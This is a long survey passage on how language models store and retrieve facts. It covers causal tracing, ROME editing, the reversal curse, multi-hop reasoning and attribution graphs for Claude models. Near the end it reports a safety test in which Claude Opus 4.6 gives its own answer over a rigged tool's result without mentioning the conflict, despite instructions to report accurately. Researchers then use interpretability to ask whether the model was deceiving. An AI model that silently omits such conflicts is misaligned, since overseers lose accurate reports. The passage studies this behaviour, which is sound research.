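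Dai and colleagues looked for facts more directly in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They scored each MLP neuron in BERT by how much its activation contributed to the probability of the right answer, and kept those that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact. Suppressing these knowledge neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. This doesn't show that the neurons contain the fact, because suppressing or amplifying a neuron that only passes the answer along would have the same effects. Other researchers have used the idea that specific neurons store facts to edit single facts by changing a few weights.

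### Relations as maps and facts as geometry

A relation may also be a calculation that works for many subjects. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues approximated everything a language model does between a subject and the answer with one linear map per relation:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject in a middle layer, and o is the activation from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W and the constants b are specific to the relation. For "located in", the same W and b should turn the Eiffel Tower's activation into one for Paris and the Colosseum's into one for Rome. This worked well for some relations but not for others, including some for which the model gave correct answers. Where it works, s must already contain the information about the answer in a form that a simple calculation can extract. The map doesn't show which weights put that information there.

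*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an alternative to the lookup table. In this account, the list of numbers that represents a subject already contains the answers to all the questions about it. The Eiffel Tower's list would have one block of numbers for Paris and another for its height, and the MLP would only select the block that answers the question.

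ReLU can make this selection. Let c be a number in the location block, either 0 or 1, and let g be 1 if the question is about location and 0 if it isn't. Then

ReLU(c + g − 1)

equals c for a question about location and 0 for any other question. A neuron that computes this works equally well for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, whereas the neuron with the key (1, 1, 0) works for only one fact.

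The two designs grow differently. With N subjects and R relations, a lookup table needs roughly N × R neurons, or 5,000 for 1,000 subjects and five relations. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in the geometric design a subject's list needs only

6R log N + 1

numbers, and that the width of the MLP also grows with R log N. Doubling the number of subjects doubles the lookup table but adds only a fixed amount to the length of each list. The total number of parameters is similar, however, because every subject needs its own list. The geometric design saves neurons by keeping the facts somewhere else.

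The accounts also predict different results when the facts change. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on random facts, froze the MLP and gave the subjects new lists that encoded entirely new facts. The frozen MLP answered questions about the new facts. A lookup table should have failed, because its keys and values would still have held the old facts.

This is strong evidence for those small networks, but Ravfogel and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on large pretrained models. Each account could also be right about different layers of the same model. A name such as "Eiffel Tower" spans several tokens, so no single token starts out with the facts about the tower. Early MLPs might look them up and add them to the subject's activation, and later ones might select the fact that answers the question.

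Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, doubt that language models store each fact as a unit. In their analysis of a one-layer transformer, training splits each triple into associations between single tokens and the answer, based on how often they occur together, so the words around a name can also become associated with the answer.

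They tested this idea by training Pythia-160M, a small language model, on biographies of invented people. When each person had one biography, the model gave the first token of the right answer 96% of the time on the training texts but 15% of the time in new wordings. With five differently worded biographies per person, it scored 95% in new wordings. A model that has stored an entry for a fact should be able to retrieve it however the question is phrased, so the model trained on single biographies had memorised the texts without storing such entries.

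### Labels from logic and WordNet

Researchers can also write a knowledge base about the network itself, with triples such as (neuron 196, responds to, house). To label neurons in image models, they often use intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of image regions where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one is true.

A single concept may fit poorly, so Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 regions, of which 60 show rivers and 40 show lakes, and the images contain 80 regions with rivers and 50 with lakes. If 20 of the 30 regions where the neuron stays inactive show frozen water, and none of the others do, the scores are:

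| Label | IoU |
|---|---|
| river | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| river OR lake | 100/130 = 0.77 |
| (river OR lake) AND NOT frozen | 100/110 = 0.91 |

A formula says exactly which regions it covers, but a longer formula has more chances to fit by accident.

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu added labels from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Since dogs and cats are animals, every region marked "dog" or "cat" also counts as "animal". This raised the number of available concepts from 672 to 1,177.

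The best label still depended on which score was used. For neuron 196 in one layer of the image model ResNet-18, "house" had the highest IoU, at only 0.098. Massidda and Bacciu also calculated the share of a concept's regions in which the neuron is active, which was highest for "bandstand", at 0.631. This measure can be used to find several concepts for a polysemantic neuron, but it doesn't account for how often the neuron is active outside those regions.

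The hierarchy's rules also don't apply to the labels. Every house is a building, but the neuron's IoU for "building" was 0.031, so inferring (neuron 196, responds to, building) from the label "house" would give a much worse description.

Massidda and Bacciu then used the hierarchy to group neurons with related labels. One group in the image model AlexNet had 27 neurons and six labels for clothing. Ablating this group lowered accuracy on pictures of clothing shops by eight percentage points, more than for any other type of scene. Ablating only the neurons labelled "jersey" lowered it by five points. The labels therefore helped to predict which tasks an ablation would impair.

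### Networks with a built-in fact store

Researchers can build a network that has entries instead of searching a finished network for them. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) replaced every MLP in a small language model with 128 memory slots and a table of links between them. For each token, researchers can see which slots the model uses and how it moves from one to another. However, each slot holds a list of numbers rather than a statement, so somebody still has to work out what it means. The model was also worse at predicting text than an ordinary transformer with about 25% more parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 36.6, compared with 26.9 for the ordinary transformer.

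*ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a memory of one million readable entries, each a text of up to 16 tokens. At every layer, the model compares its activation with the keys of the entries, selects a few candidates and retrieves the best match. One fifth of the entries contain facts from Wikipedia and stay fixed during training, while the others change as the model learns.

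The researchers tested the model on facts that were in its fixed entries but not in the training texts. After training on 100,000 examples, ExplicitLM chose the correct missing object of a triple 80.9% of the time, compared with 56.8% for an ordinary transformer. On two easier tasks, naming a relation and judging whether a statement was true, it was ahead by less than one percentage point. Only ExplicitLM had access to the tested facts, so the results show that it can use its memory, but they don't show that explicit entries store facts better than weights do.

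The retrieved entries also don't fully explain the answers. When naming relations, the model retrieved a relevant entry in at least one layer for 71% of its correct answers and 23% of its wrong ones. It presumably relied on its weights for the other 29% of its correct answers. When Yu and colleagues inserted the most relevant entry by hand in two layers, accuracy on missing objects rose only from 79.1% to 81.0%, so most of the remaining errors were not caused by failing to find the right entry. A stricter test of whether an answer comes from an entry would be to change the entry, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

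## Do the facts in a network behave like entries in a knowledge base?

The effects of editing an ordinary database to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome are easy to predict. The edit changes one record in a known place. Every query about the tower's location then returns Rome, while queries about its height or about the Colosseum return the same answers as before. If the database also has a rule that whatever is in Rome is in Italy, it will place the tower in Italy too.

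The storage claim is that a network keeps its facts as separate entries. If this is true of a language model, each fact should have a location, researchers should be able to change it there without disturbing other facts, and the model's answers to questions that depend on the fact should change too.

### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the location of facts with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model works normally and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation from the first run. The effect of that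 activation is

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and the restored activation) − P(Seattle, with noise)

where IE stands for indirect effect and P is the probability of the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

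### Rewriting one entry

To test this, they wrote new facts into a single MLP with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the MLP's second matrix of weights, W, as a memory. A key k is now the list of all the MLP's neuron activations for a subject, whereas in the lookup-table account each neuron had a key of its own. The value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To give the subject with key k* a new value v*, ROME replaces W with

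W_new = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the change needed in the subject's value. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the keys of other subjects overlap, and C⁻¹ directs the change away from those keys.

Suppose a memory holds only two keys, (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0.6, 0.8) for the Colosseum. Without C⁻¹, an edit to the Eiffel Tower would also give the Colosseum 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the change. With C⁻¹, the edit uses C⁻¹k* = (1, −0.75) in place of k* = (1, 0). The Eiffel Tower then gets 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1, the whole change, and the Colosseum gets 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. A real MLP handles far more subjects than it has neurons, so ROME can reduce this interference but not remove it.

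ROME finds v* by searching for a value that makes the model give the new answer, while changing its completion of "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each of which inserted a false fact, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They then checked whether the model gave the new object (medicine) a higher probability than the old one (physics), and whether similar subjects kept the old object:

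| Method | New object preferred | New object preferred in other wordings | Similar subjects keep the old object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME's results look much like edits to a database. After the Curie edit, the model wrote about Curie's work with "a fellow physician", but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. The test for a successful edit is lenient, since the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's most probable output. The edits also generalised best in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that causal tracing had located the facts.

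### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Yet editing layer 6 with ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, and editing any other layer they tried except the last achieved over 96%.

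If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Because ROME succeeded almost everywhere, there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. Tracing was hardly more useful when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact that the model already had.

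Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, an edit can change an answer without changing the layer that supplied it. Suppose one layer adds 5 to the score for "Paris", and somebody edits another layer so that it adds 10 to the score for "Rome". The answer changes to Rome, although the layer that supplied "Paris" is unchanged. A successful edit shows that the edited weights can control the answer, but it doesn't show that they held the old one. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions.

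They also suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this idea. They trained models from scratch with no MLPs in some layers and larger MLPs in the rest, keeping the total size the same. Models with MLPs in only the middle 70% of layers did better on several tasks than ordinary models, so other layers can take over whatever the missing MLPs normally store or compute.

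Successful edits are also weak evidence that MLPs store facts in particular. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to English grammar. In BERT, the method identified one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often describes a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

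Niu and colleagues argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge, and their tests of ROME support this. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended seeing a lawyer about a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another, it wrote that the capital of Canada is Rome but continued a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling Ottawa the capital of Canada. The toothache result is the more serious problem for the storage claim, because if the model used a single entry about treating toothache, its answer should not depend on which synonym a person uses. The Ottawa result is less serious because a table that people can search only by subject would have the same limitation, and Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in only one direction.

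### Several routes to the same fact

Tracing also can't easily show whether a layer retrieves a fact or just passes it on, because restoring an activation restores everything that earlier layers contributed to it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoided this problem by swapping weights instead of activations. They trained four existing models, including versions of Gemma and Llama 3, on 1,000 invented facts about which actors starred together. Then they ran each original model with the newly trained weights at certain tokens only, and asked it to complete a sentence with the name of an actor's co-star. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely.

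The models did almost as well as fully retrained ones when they used the new weights at only two places, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. When they used the new weights everywhere except those two places, they were almost never right. In some cases, one of the two was enough. A model can therefore add the new fact to the actor's activations while reading the name, or retrieve it just before answering. In Gemma and Llama, retrieval just before the answer relied mainly on MLPs and attention weights in the final layers, far from the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified.

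Facts learned in a short extra round of training may not be typical of what a model knows. Both routes were weaker when Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on real Wikipedia articles about new films. But *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) also found several routes to facts that models learned in their original training, such as that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German.

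They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the activations for "Angela Merkel" without changing the answer. Up to that layer, they looked for a route, a set of layers that is enough to produce "German" and from which no layer can be missing. The name's activations passed only through the layers on the route. At the skipped layers, the rest of the model received activations for another name, such as Bill Gates, so those layers could not contribute anything about Merkel. The researchers then searched again without the limit on depth, which often turned up a different route. They used 2,000 facts for each model:

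| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Main route: average length in layers | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main route: average final layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative route: average length in layers | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Alternative route: average final layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The lengths count the token's initial embedding as a layer. For about a third of the facts, the beginning of the main route also worked with the end of the alternative route.

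These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored as one entry in one place. But they are stronger evidence about retrieval than about storage, because a layer on the route may only convert the name's activations into a form that a later layer can use. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may never use the alternative routes when nobody interferes with it. Their results suggest another reason why editing and tracing disagree. An edit can succeed by changing any necessary step on the route, wherever the fact comes from.

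### The consequences of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits have the right consequences. They represent a model's knowledge as a set of triples and define an edit's ripple effect as all the other triples that should change with it. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Prince should become the brother's sibling. The brother should also be among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. Prince's mother should stay the same.

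The researchers counted only successful edits and questions based on facts that the model could state correctly before the edit. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered 26.5% of questions about logical consequences, such as the brother's sibling, and about 38% of two-step questions, such as the one about the record company. It correctly answered only 37.6% of questions about facts that should have stayed the same, such as Prince's mother.

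The original tests of ROME checked the same kind of fact about other subjects, and most of these facts survived. Cohen and colleagues instead checked other facts about the same subject, and the model lost most of them. ROME uses the subject as its key, so it is unsurprising that facts about that subject are damaged most. The 2024 paper *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* traces such side effects to correlations between facts in the model's activations.

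The models did much better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For edits to randomly chosen facts, LLaMA averaged 82.5% with this method and 48.7% with ROME. LLaMA can therefore infer many of the consequences of a new fact, but it often doesn't after a ROME edit.

In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits, LLaMA kept its old answer only 20.5% of the time. Otherwise, it avoided answering or wrote something wrong or unrelated. Tests of ripple effects therefore partly measure the damage an editing method does. Testing a model on facts it learned through ordinary training is a fairer way to find out whether it combines what it knows.

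### Reversed facts and two-step questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on facts stated in one direction and found that the models failed to learn them in the other. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the experiment, which used training sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the researchers gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than random words.

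A knowledge base could easily answer this question, because a query can leave any part of a triple blank. In this respect a model's facts are more like entries in a printed dictionary, where people can look up a word to find its meaning but can't easily look up a meaning to find the word.

The problem depends partly on how a model learns. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the failure persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They greatly reduced it by also training models on reversed text. GPT-4.1's answers about the missing spouse triples showed that it still had a similar weakness in 2025.

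Two-step questions, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", test whether a model can combine facts. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A right answer is good evidence only if the model could not have taken a shortcut, such as remembering texts that mention both the first and last items, here Tesla and radon. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in the training data (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

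*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out shortcuts by using invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could combine an invented fact with a real one but failed to combine two invented facts that they had learned separately, so having both entries was not enough. Earlier studies summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often retrieve the intermediate item, here the number 86, but don't use it in later layers. This could happen if the layers that would look up element 86 come before the one that produces the number.

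Newer models are much better at such questions, even when they have to answer without writing out any steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Claude Opus 4 was right on 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step ones, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still does badly on some of the problems. The failure to combine facts is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But Gemini's score fell by almost half with one more step, whereas a database with all the facts and a rule for combining them would answer both kinds equally well.

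### What a model knows and how it stores it

These findings are strong evidence against the storage claim, but a knowledge base can still be a good description of what a model knows, even if it is a poor description of how the model stores it. The table of sums for the toy addition network is a description of this kind. Someone who wants to know which facts a model will state about a person, or how often it is wrong about a topic, doesn't need to know which layers are involved.

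Under this defence, the knowledge base is still behaviourally faithful, and still falsifiable, since anyone can ask the model again and compare its answers with the entries. It is no longer explanatorily faithful, because the entries need not match anything in the activations. For the same reason, it no longer meets two of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a mechanistic explanation: that it refer to things that exist in the network, and that it trace the steps from cause to effect. It is also incomplete, because it covers none of the mechanism behind the answers.

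A faithful description also loses some simplicity. If a model can retrieve some facts in only one direction, the description can't save space with a rule such as the symmetry of marriage and has to list each direction separately. It may even need separate entries for "toothache" and "tooth pain". The more of these inconsistencies it records, the closer it comes to a plain list of questions and answers.

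This matters little to an auditor surveying a model's factual errors, but much more to an engineer trying to correct one. A list of the model's answers about Prince doesn't show that editing the model to add a brother may stop it from correctly naming his mother.

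## What happens when two forms of explanation are applied to the same behaviour?

Researchers have explained a few behaviours of language models using more than one form of explanation, so we can check whether the explanations agree. Many of these comparisons rely on attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. An attribution graph is a causal graph of how a model produced one output on one prompt, with nodes labelled in English.

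### Causal graphs with English labels

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and approximates the MLP's output using only a few active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

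Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as an "error node", and fix the attention patterns at their original values. On that prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

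With attention fixed, the input to a feature t is a simple sum over the earlier nodes s:

input to t = Σ a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier node and w_(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers then remove the nodes with little influence on the output, label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar features.

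Two scores measure how much the error nodes leave unexplained. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. If a graph is a chain of three steps and error nodes supply 10% of the input at each step, the completeness score is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

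One representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.902 and 0.617 on the same two measures. Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers its completeness. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one with 55 nodes had 0.70. The published diagrams are simpler still, and the researchers did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

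The unexplained part can be essential. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits of SAE features in which the interpreted part reached a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

Fixing the attention patterns creates another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

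An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. They usually suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation in the original model. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

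Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

Labelling and grouping the features of one attribution graph can take a researcher one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do it for about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. Another language model could recognise the first model's groups from a description about as easily as groups made by people.

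### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 and then for a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit exactly, with features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and then for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

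When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the same algorithm as the four-rule causal model of the toy addition network, with S = 15, C = 1 and T = 9. They also traced how the model got 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model's account is plausible and gives the right answer, but it does not match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learned to add through a separate process.

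The interventions support the idea that the model handles the last digit separately. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

However, carrying would also give the answer 98. Replacing the 6 with a 9 in the causal model gives S = 18, C = 1 and T = 9, which makes 98. A better test would use last digits that add up to less than 10. If the inserted features stood for 2 + 2, the causal model would not carry and would answer 84, whereas the parallel pathways would give 94, the number near 92 that ends in 4. The main evidence against carrying is that the graph contains no feature for it. This is weaker evidence than a failed swap, because an error node could contain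 the carry. In Llama 3.1 8B, a search for the carry found only a subspace that the model hardly uses.

Part of the graph resembles a knowledge base. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 works like the triple (6 + 9, ends in, 5), and the model seems to have memorised the table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why a network needs such entries. Before the threshold, a feature that reads two numbers x and y directly computes a sum f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) − b, so

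f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum of exactly 5 in one step. The toy network's carry neurons avoid this problem because they respond to every sum above a threshold.

The same entry also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A triple about digits would not have led anyone to look for the feature in a bibliography.

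The English labels were the least reliable part of this explanation. The researchers first thought, based on ordinary text examples, that the feature for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They corrected the label by plotting the feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, an exhaustive check that is impossible for most concepts. Patel and colleagues' automatic labels were also too coarse to show the known structure of addition.

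### The capital of the state containing Dallas

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a knowledge base needs two triples:

- (Dallas, located in, Texas)
- (Texas, has capital, Austin)

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains the same chain. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". But the graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. The shortcut is not in the triples, because "Austin" follows from them with or without it.

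Both explanations correctly predict the effects of intervening on the middle of the chain. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. For this prompt, the triples are more than behaviourally faithful, because their intermediate value, Texas, also appears in the model's activations.

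The match with a knowledge base is only partial. Inserting a place that was not a US state sometimes took a much stronger intervention, whereas a knowledge base treats all its entries alike. The graph also shows the order in which the model retrieves the facts, but not which weights store them.

The chain is common in other models. Patel and colleagues built graphs for 100 similar questions in Gemma 2 2B, half about states and half about countries. Their method found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of the 100. Strengthening the group made the right capital more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. The model can therefore represent the right state and still give the wrong capital, which a list of correct triples can't explain.

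In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the capitals task to test the labels. They traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin", and asked a language model to predict each group's behaviour from its label alone. Human-written and model-written labels did about equally well at predicting which words activate a group (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), but model-written labels were better at predicting the group's effect on possible answers (0.81 compared with 0.65). A short label such as "state" may be enough for a person reading the diagram, but it gives little information about which answers the group favours.

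### Editing a rhyme from rabbit to mouse

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, plans rhymes before starting a line rather than waiting until its end. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing them there affected the final word, but making the same change at other tokens did not. In 25 other poems, inserting a planned word at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

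Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the study on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). At the line break, the verbalizer's description kept mentioning a rabbit. The researchers changed every "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations, subtracted one from the other to get a difference Δ, and added it to the original activation h:

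h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. The change is similar to an interchange intervention, except that the new value comes from an edited sentence instead of another input.

The toy addition network shows why the subtraction helps. For 47 + 38, the activations of the two carry neurons are (6, 5). Suppose the reconstructor returns (5, 4) for "the ones digits add up to 15" and (0, 0) for "the ones digits add up to 8". The difference is (−5, −4), and adding it at full length to (6, 5) gives (1, 1). The carry is now 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer changes from 85 to 75. The edit works even though the reconstructed activations, (5, 4), differ slightly from the original ones.

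In Opus 4.6, the edit succeeded about half the time. At high strengths, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines became strange, such as one about a mouse in "a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning.

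The successes are causal evidence that the line break carries information about the rhyme. They don't confirm any one sentence of the description, because the researchers changed every mention of the rabbit at once, including mentions in quotations that the verbalizer had invented. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the claim about the rhyme may be false, the plan may be in another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have produced a poor activation.

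The successes also have a simpler explanation. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the edit may just make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a line in its instructions said that even numbers earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions at one token of that line, changing "reward" to "penalty". The model gave odd numbers more often than it did without the edit or after a random change. The edit only reversed the value of even numbers, so the result is good evidence that the model used this information to choose its answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

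### Checking a story about a rigged tool

During safety testing, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

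They checked the verbalizer's description with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. Both these features and one for the tool's 92 contributed to the final answer, but the model attended more strongly to its own earlier result. The graph therefore supports the claim about where 491 came from. This agreement is stronger evidence than a second description from the same verbalizer would be, because the graph includes only features that were active, whereas a verbalizer can describe a calculation that never took place.

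The graph does not show whether the model was being deceptive, because features for 91 and 92 would compete in the same way whether the model was hiding the conflict or had trusted its own arithmetic. The graph's arrows are also estimates based on gradients. A direct test of the mechanism would be to suppress the early features for 91 and check whether the model reports 492.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) outlines a larger system that would combine English explanations with tests in a similar way. A doctor or other expert would ask about a model's behaviour in ordinary language, and the system would turn the question into hypotheses about the model's internals and test them. It would then explain the result in the expert's own terms and correct the model, predicting the correction's side effects. The paper is a research agenda, so how well the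 parts would work together is not yet known.

### Training explanations with swaps

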